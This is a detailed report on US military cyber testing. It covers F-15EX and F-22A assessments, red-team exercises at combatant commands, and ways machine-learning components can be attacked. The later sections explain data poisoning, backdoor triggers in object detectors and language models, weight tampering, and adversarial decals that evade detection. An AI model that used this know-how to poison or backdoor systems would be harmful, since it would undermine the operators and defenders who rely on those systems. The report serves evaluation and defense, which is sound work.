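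Commercial clouds raise a similar problem, and a provider may also run other customers' software on the same machines. The Defense Department's *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2024) assigns cybersecurity duties to the department's own offices, but the provider still controls the underlying equipment. The provider has good reason to forbid an attack that could affect another customer, such as a hospital or a bank. A red team might therefore test the military's accounts and software but have to assume that the provider's protections work. The Director's office has named testing in commercial clouds as a challenge.

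### Which F-15EX to test

A test article that differs from the fielded weapon can make the weapon seem more or less vulnerable than it is. The article may contain flaws that the manufacturer has since removed, or lack new equipment that has flaws of its own.

The Air Force buys the F-15EX fighter in production lots whose equipment can differ. In June 2024, testers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida carried out a cooperative assessment of a Lot 1B aircraft, but examined only some of its new systems. The Director's office wrote in *F-15EX Eagle II*, its entry for that fiscal year, that it could not evaluate the fighter's cyber posture without more cooperative and adversarial testing, including on an aircraft from Lot 2 or later. The department still approved full-rate production that June, and the first operational unit received its first F-15EX.

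The Air Force met that condition by later moving from Lot 2 to Lot 3, which probably gave testers an aircraft closer to what units will fly in the future. But if Lot 2 aircraft differ in ways that matter to an attacker, the results may not apply to them. The testing also came late. The Director's office approved a detailed plan for the cooperative assessment only in June 2025, and the adversarial assessment was due about two years after the office called for cyber testing on a production-representative aircraft.

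The longer disagreement is about the test fleet as a whole, and the public record shows no open dispute over Lot 3. In its fiscal year 2025 entry, the Director's office recommended modifying the test aircraft to match later production lots, as it had in each of the previous three years. Before that, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group, had complained in *Dangerous Testing Plan for the F-15EX* that the program office was pushing to start operational testing before the new systems were fully integrated into production-representative aircraft. The Director's repeated recommendation supports at least POGO's basic complaint.

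The Air Force also had a practical difficulty because the design was still changing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15EX and Its Electronic Warfare Suite Both Face Supply Chain Issues* reported GAO's finding that cyber testing would continue on later aircraft because of planned changes to the fielded configuration. Testers may have to repeat their work if they start early, but waiting for a final design may delay their findings until most of the aircraft have been built.

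### White cards, laboratories and cyber ranges

When testers cannot carry out an attack live, they can simulate its effects with a white card. A test official might tell a radar crew, "Your display has frozen," or switch the display off, and then record how the crew copes while carrying out a real mission. The method is cheap and safe, but it does not prove that an attacker could get in and cause this particular failure, or that the crew would recognize it without being told. For a program under oversight, the Director's approval of the test plan and any later changes also covers white cards.

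Laboratories provide better evidence about the equipment. The accepted reasons for using one in a Navy test include danger to life, damage that would stop a unit from meeting its commitments, loss of a certification, security concerns and the lack of an available ship or aircraft. The program office must list every difference between the laboratory and the fielded system in hardware, software and connections. For a program under oversight, the Director's office must agree to the substitution. After the test, but before signing the report, OPTEVFOR decides whether the laboratory was good enough for its purpose.

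Those differences can produce false findings. A laboratory server with an old password might let the team in when the real one would not. The laboratory might also lack the maintenance modem through which an enemy could reach the fielded radar. OPTEVFOR always records the use of a laboratory as a test limitation. It may call the limitation minor if the laboratory is nearly identical to the real system and a test on the real system will follow. If the differences are large and no further test is planned, the limitation is at least major.

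The crew's behavior is the hardest thing to reproduce in a laboratory. Operators there know that nobody will die if they make a mistake, and they may have no other work to distract them. OPTEVFOR is cautious about conclusions from laboratory tests largely because authentic human responses are difficult to get that way.

Cyber ranges have the same weakness, although testers can repeat a destructive attack there many times. In its fiscal year 2025 chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the Director's office called for more investment in representative target networks and imitation enemy forces for testing cyber capabilities, and for adding cyber effects to the simulators that testers use to evaluate whole missions. Until that happens, testers may be able to measure an attack's effect on a computer but have to estimate its effect on a large air battle.

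### The F-22A in a laboratory

Scheduling conflicts were at least one reason the F-22A's cyber testing in 2025 took place in a laboratory. The Air Force had planned a cooperative assessment on an actual aircraft that April, as part of testing the fighter's fourth software release (R4), but the conflicts led to its cancellation, according to the Director's office. In May, testers held a "cyber vulnerability investigation" at the Agile Integration Laboratory in St. Louis, and the office's staff observed it.

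The Air Force may have planned both the laboratory event and the canceled one for R4. Testing of the previous release, R3, had also included a cyber vulnerability investigation, and the office did not describe the laboratory event as a replacement. The cancellation still left R4 without the planned check on an aircraft. The laboratory event could reveal flaws in the software and perhaps show how an attack would spread between components, but testers would need an aircraft to confirm that it has the same connections, settings and protections. The public entry mentions no adversarial assessment of either release, so it contains no evidence about how a pilot and maintenance crew would respond to an attack.

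The evidence may still be adequate for a verdict. The office judged the R3 testing adequate to determine survivability, and it put the cyber findings in a classified report in February 2025. It planned to assess R4's cyber survivability in another classified report in fiscal year 2026.

Even with better access, the F-22A test aircraft would still lack instruments to remove a plane from a mock battle as soon as a simulated missile hits it. A plane that should be out of the battle can therefore keep fighting and distort the result. The office judged effectiveness testing inadequate for this reason. If testers cannot reliably measure how well the aircraft performs a mission without a cyberattack, they also have no sound baseline for measuring how much an attack reduces that performance.

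### Why owners set limits and testers object

The case for limits is strongest when the harm could be permanent or could reach people outside the test. A network may be supporting real operations while the red team is on it, and a ship may have to sail the next week. The Navy accepts four main reasons for putting a component off limits: effects on real operations, death or injury, permanent damage to the component, and damage to its surroundings. Programs with naval nuclear propulsion must involve the Navy's nuclear propulsion staff from the start of planning.

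Testers object that owners can use the same rules to protect a weak system from scrutiny. POGO's *F-35 Officials Prove Need for Cyber Testing by Cancelling One* made this argument about the F-35. It quoted Gilmore, the former Director, as arguing that even a brief exchange of data gives a skilled attacker an opportunity. By that reasoning, the links that owners most want left undisturbed may also be an enemy's preferred targets.

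The Navy's rules partly address this by requiring whoever declares a component off limits to give a written reason. A lack of spare parts is not an acceptable reason. The effort of reloading an old or unique system is not enough on its own either. This seems right, because a unit that finds it that hard to restore a system after a test would struggle to recover from a real attack. But the program office is one of the authorities that can make the declaration, even though it has an interest in the verdict, and OPTEVFOR acknowledges that an authority may have reasons beyond the usual four.

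Preparation can loosen some limits. The red team can first try an attack in a laboratory to check that it causes no lasting damage, then repeat it on the real system. This takes time, but it can replace a ban based on a general fear with a narrower rule against the few actions that proved dangerous.

### Limits that bind harder on a system that learns

Technicians can usually remove malicious software from the radar's display server by restoring a clean copy. Tampering with training data is harder to undo. If a red team relabels 500 recordings of a certain drone as birds, and the program trains a new model before anyone restores the labels, correcting them would repair the dataset but not the model. The program would have to return to an earlier model or train another one from clean data, and then test it. Any other program that had copied the recordings would need to do the same.

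A program therefore has a good reason to put its live training data off limits. Training a separate model on an altered copy would show how tampering affects a model, but not whether an enemy could reach the real data. With permission from the data's owner, who may be a contractor, the red team could test access by placing a harmless marker file in the real data store and changing nothing else.

Cleanup must also cover data the system collects during the test. If the radar saves what it detects for future training, the red team's false aircraft could enter the next dataset unless testers label and remove them. Network defenders may have the same problem if their monitoring software learns from recent traffic. They can delete a list of the red team's addresses, but software that has trained on the attack may still recognize that team in the next test. To reset it, they would need a copy saved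 before the attack.

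## Testing fielded systems during combatant command exercises

A weapon can do well in both cyber assessments and still fail in a war because an enemy has attacked something it depends on. The truck-mounted radar needs fuel, spare parts, a link to the missile battery and orders from a headquarters that may be thousands of miles away. The Director's office examines these dependencies through its Cyber Assessment Program, in which red teams attack networks and systems already in use during a combatant command's war exercises. A combatant command directs forces from several services, either in one region, such as the Indo-Pacific, or for one function, such as transport.

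### How the program began

The program began with the appropriations bill for fiscal year 2003, in which Congress directed the combatant commands and the services to use major exercises to realistically evaluate information assurance and interoperability, which is the ability of different forces' systems to exchange data. Congress assigned the operational test agencies, the services' information warfare centers and the National Security Agency to help. The Director's office oversees the work and reports on progress.

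The office's chapter for fiscal year 2004, *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability Evaluations During Combatant Command and Service Exercises*, gives a planned budget of $156 million through 2009. The test agencies used most of the 2004 money to assemble teams, which fully assessed six exercises that year and partly assessed another 12.

Every team that looked for vulnerabilities found some. Most were basic, such as unprotected servers or improperly set up intrusion alarms, and a trained administrator could easily have fixed them. Some flaws came back after administrators repaired them, because someone loaded an old backup disk.

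The office also noticed that commands willing to face a red team had better defenses. It thought they prepared harder because they expected an attack. But commands that already had good defenses may also have been more willing to volunteer, so the comparison could not show how much the assessments had helped.

### Building an attack into an exercise

Under the 2004 procedure, assessors joined at the first planning conference. The red team started about nine months before the exercise. About three months later, a separate team openly inspected the networks and gave the command a list of weaknesses. A third group helped the staff fix them. The red team then attacked during the exercise, and the assessors gave the command quick feedback before writing a full report and planning the next round.

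The office now organizes this work into Cyber Readiness Campaigns, each a series of events that usually ends with the exercise. For example, leaders might discuss their backup plans in a tabletop exercise, and a red team might trigger sensors so that the defenders can adjust them. Attacks that are too risky for a working network can take place on a cyber range. In "purple team" events, the attackers and defenders work together to find a weakness, fix it and check the repair.

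The services supply the red teams, while the test agencies and federally funded research centers plan the assessments and analyze the results. Intelligence specialists help choose realistic targets. The outside specialists who help with some weapons tests also take part. The Director's office wrote in its *2024 Annual Report* that demand for them had almost doubled that year.

Breaking into a real server does not automatically affect the simulated war, so the leader of the cyber opposing force helps the exercise controllers work out what the intrusion would have done to the mission. The controllers then write that effect into the scenario. If the red team took over a fuel-ordering database, for example, the controllers might tell the staff that fuel for an air base will arrive two days late. The break-in and the staff's response would be real, but the two-day delay would be an estimate.

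### A mission that depends on many systems

An adversarial assessment before fielding mainly tests one system and the unit that uses it. In an exercise, assessors examine whether a command can carry out its mission when many systems depend on each other.

A mission that depends on many systems can be fragile even if each system is strong. Suppose a mission needs ten systems, and each has a 95 percent chance of working through a cyberattack. If the systems fail independently and have no backups, the chance that all ten keep working is about 60 percent (0.95 to the tenth power). If they all rely on the same login service, one successful attack on it could disable them all. A good backup, such as a voice radio, would improve the mission's odds.

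Assessments have found such connections between commands. In fiscal year 2018, one red team broke into a command's networks, and a second team playing the same enemy used that access to attack another command. The Director's office blamed trust relationships, in which one network accepts users or data from another. A weapon's program office might never have tested that route because it owned neither network.

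Fielded systems also change after their tests. Several systems and networks assessed in 2018 were decades old, and many people believed they were safe from modern cyberattacks. The assessors found that later technology updates, which were not part of the original design or security plan, could let an intruder in.

Exercises provide good evidence about how people work together across organizations, including problems that testers would have trouble finding by attacking a single radar. In fiscal year 2025, the Director's office found deficiencies in how ships reported and classified cyber incidents and in how the services shared cyber intelligence within a command's region. It also found gaps in the process for sending out the teams that help defend networks.

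The causes of a failure are harder to identify in an exercise. If fuel reaches the air base late, the reason might be the cyberattack, a planning mistake or the weather. A test team can sometimes fly the same drone mission with and without an attack, but a command can hardly repeat a large exercise just to provide a comparison.

Commands can act on the findings quickly. After one assessment in 2018, a major command fixed every vulnerability within 60 days, and the assessors verified the repairs. Findings can also influence a system still in development. The Joint Fires Network, a top priority for Indo-Pacific Command, went through a red team assessment and a review of its design in fiscal year 2024, before its planned transfer to a program office. Its developers were addressing the findings as they continued to build it.

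### Persistent operations

In a persistent cyber operation, a red team keeps its access to a network for months. It can explore slowly, gain the privileges of more powerful accounts and move to neighboring systems, then wait for a useful moment to cause harm. Another red team may take over this access when an exercise starts.

A long-running assessment resembles the work of a foreign intelligence service more closely than a one- or two-week test does. An enemy preparing for war would probably want to be inside the networks before the fighting began. A team with little time has to scan quickly and noisily, which makes it easier to catch, while a team with more time can spread the same activity over weeks. The slower team might learn, for example, that the radar's administrators restore a particular server every Friday from a backup that nobody checks.

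In its fiscal year 2021 chapter, *Cyber Assessment Program*, the Director's office said that a shortage of planners and operators had made the early operations at six combatant commands more "part-time" than persistent. The next year, it reorganized the operations around missions that cross regional boundaries.

A mission in fiscal year 2023 lasted about six months and used three red teams in several parts of the world. According to the Director's office, it supported two linked exercises, one at the Indo-Pacific Command and one at the Transportation Command. The red teams used real intelligence to choose their targets. Linking the exercises could reveal whether an intruder in the transport networks could delay forces that the Indo-Pacific Command was expecting.

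The program ran eight persistent operations in fiscal year 2024 and six in 2025. That year, the red teams used access they had gained at commands around the world to prepare attacks in other regions. This also saves effort, because one team's access to a shared network can support exercises at several commands.

Even these operations differ from a real intrusion. Cyber Command's guidance requires red teams to report critical findings immediately, whereas a foreign intruder would keep them secret. Reporting protects the network, but the defenders may then close a route the team planned to use months later.

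### The record since 2018

The program conducted more than 50 assessments in fiscal year 2018, nearly 40 in 2019 and 45 in 2021. The activity tables in the office's annual reports give these totals for five of the years since 2018:

| Fiscal year | All events | Assessments of mission effects in exercises |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 54 | 29 |
| 2022 | 49 | 13 |
| 2023 | 50 | 15 |
| 2024 | 78 | 15 |
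| 2025 | 72 | 16 |

The totals cover very different kinds of work. Some of the 2025 events were physical break-in tests, and 12 were assessments of American non-kinetic attack capabilities. The office has also changed its categories, so the comparison with 2018 is rough. Still, the large increase after 2023 came almost entirely from events other than the exercise assessments, so it is poor evidence that more commands have practiced fighting through a cyberattack.

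The published findings suggest that commands have become better at keeping intruders out. Red teams had more difficulty breaking in or keeping their access in some of the 2018 assessments, and defenders at several commands stopped more attacks in 2023. In 2024, red teams again found many networks harder to enter. In both 2023 and 2024, however, red teams that got past the outer defenses generally achieved their aims. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because red teams are less capable than the strongest enemies.

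In fiscal year 2025, the program was active at every combatant command. The office observed better cyber defense at Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear operations. The improvement was especially clear in how the command combined data from sensors on several networks. Navy ships also reported more incidents when red teams attacked them, which can mean that crews noticed attacks they might otherwise have missed. But connections between systems and networks continued to make local vulnerabilities more dangerous.

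Weak physical security remained a way into the networks. Teams carried out nine missions to test whether an intruder could get into secure facilities, and on several missions they found weaknesses that made a later cyberattack possible.

### What the assessments found about zero trust

Traditional network security relies heavily on a guarded perimeter. Under zero trust, defenders assume that an intruder may already be inside, so the network checks each user and device before granting access to particular data. For example, the radar's maintenance laptop could not open files on the display server merely by being on the same base network.

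The fiscal year 2022 assessments indicated that even partial zero trust could help a command continue its mission if it had well-trained defenders. At at least two commands, red teams could not break into or move around the headquarters network, even after receiving some access. The Director's office attributed this to the commands' staffs hardening those networks, but did not specify how much of that work was zero trust.

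No command had a complete version. The office found continuing problems with multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and with limiting users to the data they needed. Dividing large networks into separately protected parts was also difficult.

These results are encouraging but do not isolate the effect of zero trust. A command that adopts new protections may also have more money or better defenders, and the office considered trained defenders the most important factor. Later assessments showed how easily the protections could fail. On one classified network in 2024, poor basic maintenance made them ineffective. On another, software problems kept the data protection from working at all during the assessment.

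### Cyberattacks by radio

An aircraft may have no internet connection but still receive data through its antennas. In a radio-frequency cyberattack, the enemy transmits a signal containing data that interfere with the receiving system. Ordinary jamming drowns out a useful signal with noise, and its effect generally ends when the jammer is turned off. Harmful data might instead crash the software, and the crew might have to restart it even after the transmission ended.

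The Director's office reported in 2022 that relatively simple attacks of this kind could cause major mission disruptions. Its evidence came from the program's own events, large exercises and a few operational tests. In fiscal year 2023, it reported that relatively simple radio attacks had caused critical mission disruptions.

A Pentagon spokesperson argued in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon weapons tester evolving assessment of radio frequency-enabled cyberattacks* that better protection of ordinary networks may make cyberattacks by radio more attractive, while acknowledging that they are harder to carry out. The program had worked with the Air Force's office for protecting weapons against cyberattack, and in 2023 they developed ways to reduce the effects of such attacks in a small number of major exercises.

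Much of the work concerned transponders, the radio devices that identify friendly aircraft. The program combined two years of data on what could happen if transponders malfunctioned or an enemy manipulated their messages. It also developed tools to safely reproduce these effects on aircraft flying in exercises. If a friendly aircraft stopped identifying itself correctly, a missile crew might hold fire while checking its identity, or mistake it for an enemy.

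The strength of this evidence is uncertain. The public reports do not identify the disrupted missions or give the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the attacks worked. The program also inserted effects based on potential attacks into some exercises. This can show how much trouble a false transponder message would cause, but not whether an enemy could transmit one. The office planned to move its mature radio attack methods into operational tests of individual systems, where testers could examine both questions.

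### Preparing to assess AI

The program has spent several years preparing to attack AI-enabled systems. In fiscal year 2023, it held the first in a series of tabletop exercises on a technology recommended by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. It also arranged to set up a permanent range environment for assessing such systems and looked for models that red teams could practice attacking.

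In October 2024, at the start of fiscal year 2025, participants in an event at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Crane, Indiana, paired attacking and defending AI capabilities to improve methods for evaluating their cybersecurity. The program also hosted three working groups on AI and machine learning that fiscal year. Its activity table lists two AI assessments for 2024 and one for 2025 but gives no results, so readers cannot tell from it whether a red team changed a model's behavior during a realistic mission.

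In 2024, the program also experimented with using large language models to find trends across several hundred past assessments and to help develop red team tools. Large archives from exercises could be useful for finding trends, although the patterns would partly reflect which attacks the commands had allowed.

### Training aims and realistic attacks

A commander holds an exercise mainly to train people, and a successful cyberattack can disrupt that training. If a red team disabled a headquarters' planning network on the first morning of a ten-day exercise, hundreds of staff might lose their chance to practice planning air operations or moving supplies. The controllers might therefore allow only a four-hour outage on the third day. The assessors would learn how the staff coped for four hours, but not whether the command could fight for a week without the network.

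The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered realistic cyber conditions in major exercises in 2011. In 2018, the Director's office wrote that realistic demonstrations of fighting through a cyberattack were still not routine. In 2021, every exercise in the program included a red team, but organizers seldom allowed it to cause representative effects. The office warned that this gave troops and leaders "a false sense of confidence".

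Training goals still took priority over realistic threats in 2022. The office recommended making the ability to fight through a cyberattack an objective of every major exercise, which would give commanders a training reason to allow more disruption. Some commands, especially the Indo-Pacific Command, have since moved toward rehearsing actual missions. But in 2024, organizers still usually decided that an unrestricted red team would interfere with too much other training. Commands also seldom fully practiced their backup communications plans, so the assessors had little evidence of whether those plans would work.

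Giving red teams access at the start can make better use of limited exercise time. In 2024, the office recommended doing this routinely, and its 2016 memorandum had allowed much the same in weapons tests. Persistent operations before the exercise can still provide some evidence about the outer defenses.

Wargames can cover attacks that a command will not allow on its real networks. The program ran its first full cyber wargame during the African Lion exercise in 2024. Participants moved virtual cyber forces around a simulated network and had to decide what to defend. Wargames let leaders practice such hard choices, but they cannot show whether a real backup server will start.

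Exercises, like weapons tests, leave a gap in the assessment of commercial clouds. In 2021 and 2022, the department's contracts did not let it independently assess infrastructure owned by the cloud companies. Congress later required realistic assessments, but in 2024 the office reported that the department was still moving critical data to commercial clouds without conducting its own assessments.

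### Classified results and uncertain funding

The program prepares classified reports on its assessments. Sometimes the public can see little more than a title and a date, as with the European Command and Navy assessments that the Director's office listed for November 2023. Secrecy is easy to justify when a report describes unrepaired weaknesses in a command that might have to fight at short notice. But it keeps outsiders from checking how strong the red team was, which attacks the organizers prohibited or how often the defenders succeeded. The annual reports provide summaries, but Terrill reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon had decided to stop publishing test reports, so the public may lose those too.

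The program's 2026 budget is also unclear. HigherGov's *Operational Test and Evaluation*, a summary of the office's budget papers, shows that the same budget line pays for research centers, travel, technical support and cyber assessments during exercises. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon proposed cutting $45.4 million from the office's advisory and assistance services, according to GovWin IQ's *Cuts to Advisory and Assistance Services*. Such a cut could affect the outside experts who work on the assessments, but the published summary does not give the program's share.

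Congress has supported the office as a whole. House appropriators saw a growing need for independent testing, especially of cyber and electromagnetic capabilities (Bertuca, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*, 2025). In January 2026, lawmakers again expressed strong support in a statement accompanying the defense spending bill, but the language was not legally binding (Bloomberg Government, *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth*, 2026). Money alone may not be enough to maintain the program, since GAO found that staff cuts were limiting the office's oversight of weapons (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026).

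## Where a machine-learning component can be attacked

The red teams in these exercises mostly attack networks. A machine-learning component gives an enemy other ways to interfere with a weapon, some of which can be used years before the mission or outside any computer. Suppose the drone that sends vehicle positions to a missile battery finds the vehicles with an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object in a picture, names the object and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The drone reports a tank if the detector names an object as a tank with confidence above 0.5.

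The Defense Department's manual on testing AI-enabled systems (2024) requires live fire testing of AI-enabled weapons to include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction, and to consider attacks on the weapon's data, model and sensors. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) provides a common vocabulary for these attacks and sorts them by when they happen, what the attacker wants, and what the attacker controls and knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs.

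### Collecting, labeling and storing the pictures

Developers might collect training pictures from drone flights, suppliers and public datasets. An enemy can influence the drone's pictures without touching a computer. If it covers its tanks with blue tarpaulins whenever drones are overhead, a model trained on the pictures might rely on the tarpaulins and miss an uncovered tank. An enemy can also post altered pictures where developers are likely to find them. NIST warns that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. A vulnerability scan would not flag any of these pictures, because they are ordinary image files.

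Next, people label the objects. An attacker who wants tanks labeled as trucks needs a labeler's password or a labeler willing to cheat. A scan might find a weakness in the labeling website, but it would not detect a tank with the wrong label.

To change pictures already in storage, an attacker normally has to break into the server or have an account on it. A scan is more useful here because it may find the missing security update that would let an intruder in, but it would not reveal which pictures the intruder had changed. To detect those changes, the program could record a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Checksums reveal only changes made after they are recorded, so pictures that a supplier had poisoned before delivery would pass the check.

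### What poisoned data does

Let θ stand for the values that training adjusts, and L for the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. Let D be the clean training data and P a limited set of examples that the attacker adds. Training then produces:

θ(P) = the values θ that minimize L(θ; D + P)

The attacker wants the trained model to do badly on some set of target cases, T, and so chooses the added examples to:

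maximize L(θ(P); T)

Solving this exactly takes a lot of computation, because the attacker would have to train a new model to see the effect of each possible P. Attackers can instead practice on their own model, or simply mislabel some examples, which NIST calls label flipping.

The choice of T determines the kind of attack. If T includes every sort of picture, the attack is availability poisoning, which makes the whole model worse. Developers can usually detect it with ordinary accuracy checks. In targeted poisoning, T is a small set of cases, such as pictures of one type of missile launcher. If only 20 of the 10,000 pictures in a test set show that launcher, a model that misses all 20 loses 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

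In backdoor poisoning, the attacker teaches the model to make a mistake whenever a hidden trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise. In the earliest version, researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels, so the model learned to connect the patch with the wrong answer. Attackers who cannot change the labels can still plant a backdoor, but they typically need more poisoned pictures.

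The trigger can be an everyday object. *DETOUR* (2026) describes an attack on object detectors that uses a mug. The researchers photographed the mug from several viewpoints and inserted the images into training pictures at many positions and sizes, so that the trigger would work almost anywhere in a scene. For a tank, the trigger might be a common fuel can on the roof. Testers who never showed the drone a tank with a fuel can would not discover the fault.

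### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a very large training dataset dilutes the effect of a few bad examples on a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion adjustable values, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced gibberish after the trigger but normal text otherwise.

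A hundred poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough for models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. If success depended on that percentage, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

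Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed. However, continued training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from the initial training survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant.

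The experiment is a good reason not to rely on a dataset's size for protection, but the figure of 250 does not apply to the drone. Producing gibberish after an exact phrase is probably easier to learn than missing any tank with a fuel can on it, at any distance and in any light.

Poisoned data alone also seems less dependable against object detectors. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) trained four types of detector on pictures of traffic signs, with a blue square as the trigger meant to make a detector miss a sign. They then tested the detectors on photographs of physical signs with the trigger in matching positions. Existing methods, which change only the training data, caused the detectors to miss from less than 1 percent to about 70 percent of the signs, depending on the method and the detector. Poisoning more of the data either did not help or damaged the detector's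 normal accuracy.

Dunnett and colleagues got more consistent results when they assumed that the attacker also controlled the training process. They used a poisoning rate of 50 percent for most detectors and penalized the detector for confidently recognizing any object with the blue square. The detectors then missed about 60 to 85 percent of the physical signs. On clean pictures, a standard accuracy score fell by 1 to 6 points out of 100, a drop that a program might not notice without an untampered model for comparison. Retraining on 50 or 100 clean pictures often failed to remove the backdoor.

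A traffic sign is flat and usually faces the camera, so these rates are weak evidence about a tank viewed from above by a drone. The access the attack requires is more relevant to weapons. A program may hire a contractor to train its model or rent cloud computers to train it, and an attacker at the contractor or the cloud provider might be able to alter the training process.

### From the training run to the weapon

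An attacker who reaches the training computers can change the code as well as the data. NIST's example is an attack on dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training so that it does not depend too much on any one of them. An attacker who manipulates which parts switch off can make the model worse at recognizing chosen classes, such as tanks. A vulnerability scan may flag an outdated software library on the training computer, but it is unlikely to detect an insider's change to the program's own training code.

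Developers often save time by fine-tuning a model that another organization has trained on general pictures. An attacker could plant a backdoor in that model before the developers download it. Some backdoors can survive if the developers retrain only the last few layers. The program could therefore collect and label its own tank pictures carefully and still end up with a compromised detector.

Training produces a file of numbers called weights. An intruder who can write to this file could replace it with a version that contains a backdoor, while one who can only read it could steal it and become a white-box attacker. Some file formats can also contain code that runs when a computer loads the model. An ordinary malware scan might catch such code, but it cannot detect weights that would make the drone ignore tanks with fuel cans.

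Researchers have built tools to look for backdoors, for example by trying to reconstruct the trigger. NIST notes that such methods generally assume the trigger is a fixed pattern, so a trigger that changes position or appearance could defeat them.

To run the model on the drone's small computer, engineers may compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits, then convert it for the drone's processor. An attacker who controls the conversion software or the laptop that loads the model could alter it after the developers' last check. A scan might detect that the laptop still uses its factory password but miss the altered model.

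Compressing a model can change its results even without an attacker. If rounding lowers the confidence for a tank from 0.51 to 0.49, the drone stops reporting it. The Defense Department requires evaluators to consider such effects, so testing only the developer's original model is not enough.

### Evasion: changing what the sensor sees

In an evasion attack, the model is already trained and the attacker changes its input. Let x be a picture and y the correct answer. The attacker looks for a change d to the picture that will:

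maximize L(x + d, y), with ‖d‖ ≤ e

The double bars stand for the size of the change, and e is the largest size allowed. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel. A small e keeps the altered picture looking normal to a person.

Small changes can work because they add up. Suppose a very simple model multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds the results. A positive total means "tank". If the weights have an average size of 0.02 and the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction, the total falls by:

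10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2

A picture that scored +1 now scores −1, and the model no longer reports a tank. A person would probably see no difference.

Real detectors are more complicated than this, but a white-box attacker can still calculate how each pixel affects the loss. In projected gradient descent, the attacker takes a small step in the harmful direction, cuts back any change larger than e, and repeats.

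A black-box attacker, who cannot see the model's internals, can submit many slightly different pictures to estimate which changes will make the model err. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 pictures. The attacker can also build a substitute model, design an attack against it and try that attack on the real one.

A vulnerability scan would find nothing, because the software need not contain an error. The Defense Department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists sensitivity to small input changes as one reason traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

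No simple patch fixes the problem either. Developers can add altered pictures with correct labels to the training data, but this usually makes the model less accurate on unaltered ones. They can also run the model on many noisy copies of a picture and use the most common answer. This method can provide a mathematical guarantee against changes below a certain size, but a large decal on a tank would probably exceed it. Many other defenses have failed against stronger attacks, and one group of researchers got around 13 of them.

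### Why physical attacks are harder

The evasion formula assumes that the attacker can directly edit the images the drone takes. An attacker who can do that has probably already broken into the drone. Without that access, the attacker has to change the tank or its surroundings, for example with a printed pattern, which must keep working as the drone moves and the light changes.

The attacker therefore looks for a pattern p that works well on average:

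maximize the average of L(x(p, t), y) over many conditions t

Here x(p, t) is the camera's picture of the pattern p under condition t, a combination of distance, angle, light and printing error. This method is called expectation over transformation. The best pattern for a single picture may perform poorly by this standard, because it depends on fine details that disappear when the camera moves.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals to hide vehicles from an aircraft camera looking almost straight down. They restricted the design to colors measured on a real printer, the size of a flat panel on the vehicle, and details the camera could resolve. At the image scale they used, a 2-meter decal would be about 36 pixels wide, so much of the detail in their 256-by-256 design would blur away.

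They first tested the decals on 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles that they had not used in designing them. One of the models they attacked was a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The following results are for views in which that model normally found the vehicle and the camera pointed almost straight down:

| Simulated altitude | Attack success |
|---|---:|
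| 19–30 meters | 69% |
| 30–40 meters | 18% |
| 40–50 meters | 7% |
| 50–63 meters | 4% |

The decal's success also depended on the viewing angle. Across all altitudes, it succeeded in 29 percent of views within 10 degrees of straight down and in none beyond 60 degrees.

When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate decal for each of 24 pictures, the attack on the segmentation model succeeded every time. A single printable decal, designed to work for every vehicle and viewpoint, succeeded on only 42 percent of the same pictures.

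Object detectors, like the one on the example drone, were much harder to fool. The decals never raised a detector's failure rate more than 2.6 percentage points above the rate for a comparison decal of the same size. At least half of the apparent effect came from having any object on the vehicle, not from the special pattern.

For the physical test, the researchers printed a decal and photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without it. They scaled the distances to represent a drone's altitude. In 21 pairs of pictures within the simulated altitude range, the detector found the vehicle every time, with or without the decal. The decal hid the vehicle in one of two usable pairs taken at closer range.

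Even after 21 failures in a row, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 13 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The researchers also did not photograph full-size vehicles from the air, and a military drone might use a different model or an infrared camera. Their results suggest that a flat decal is a poor way to hide from a high-flying drone, but they are weaker evidence that it would fail against a low-flying one.

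A weapon usually observes its target more than once, which also makes evasion harder. If a decal had a 70 percent chance of fooling the drone in each of ten pictures, and the chances were independent, it would work in all ten only about 3 percent of the time. Pictures taken moments apart are similar, so the real figure would probably be higher. Hiding the tank for only a few seconds might also be enough for an enemy.

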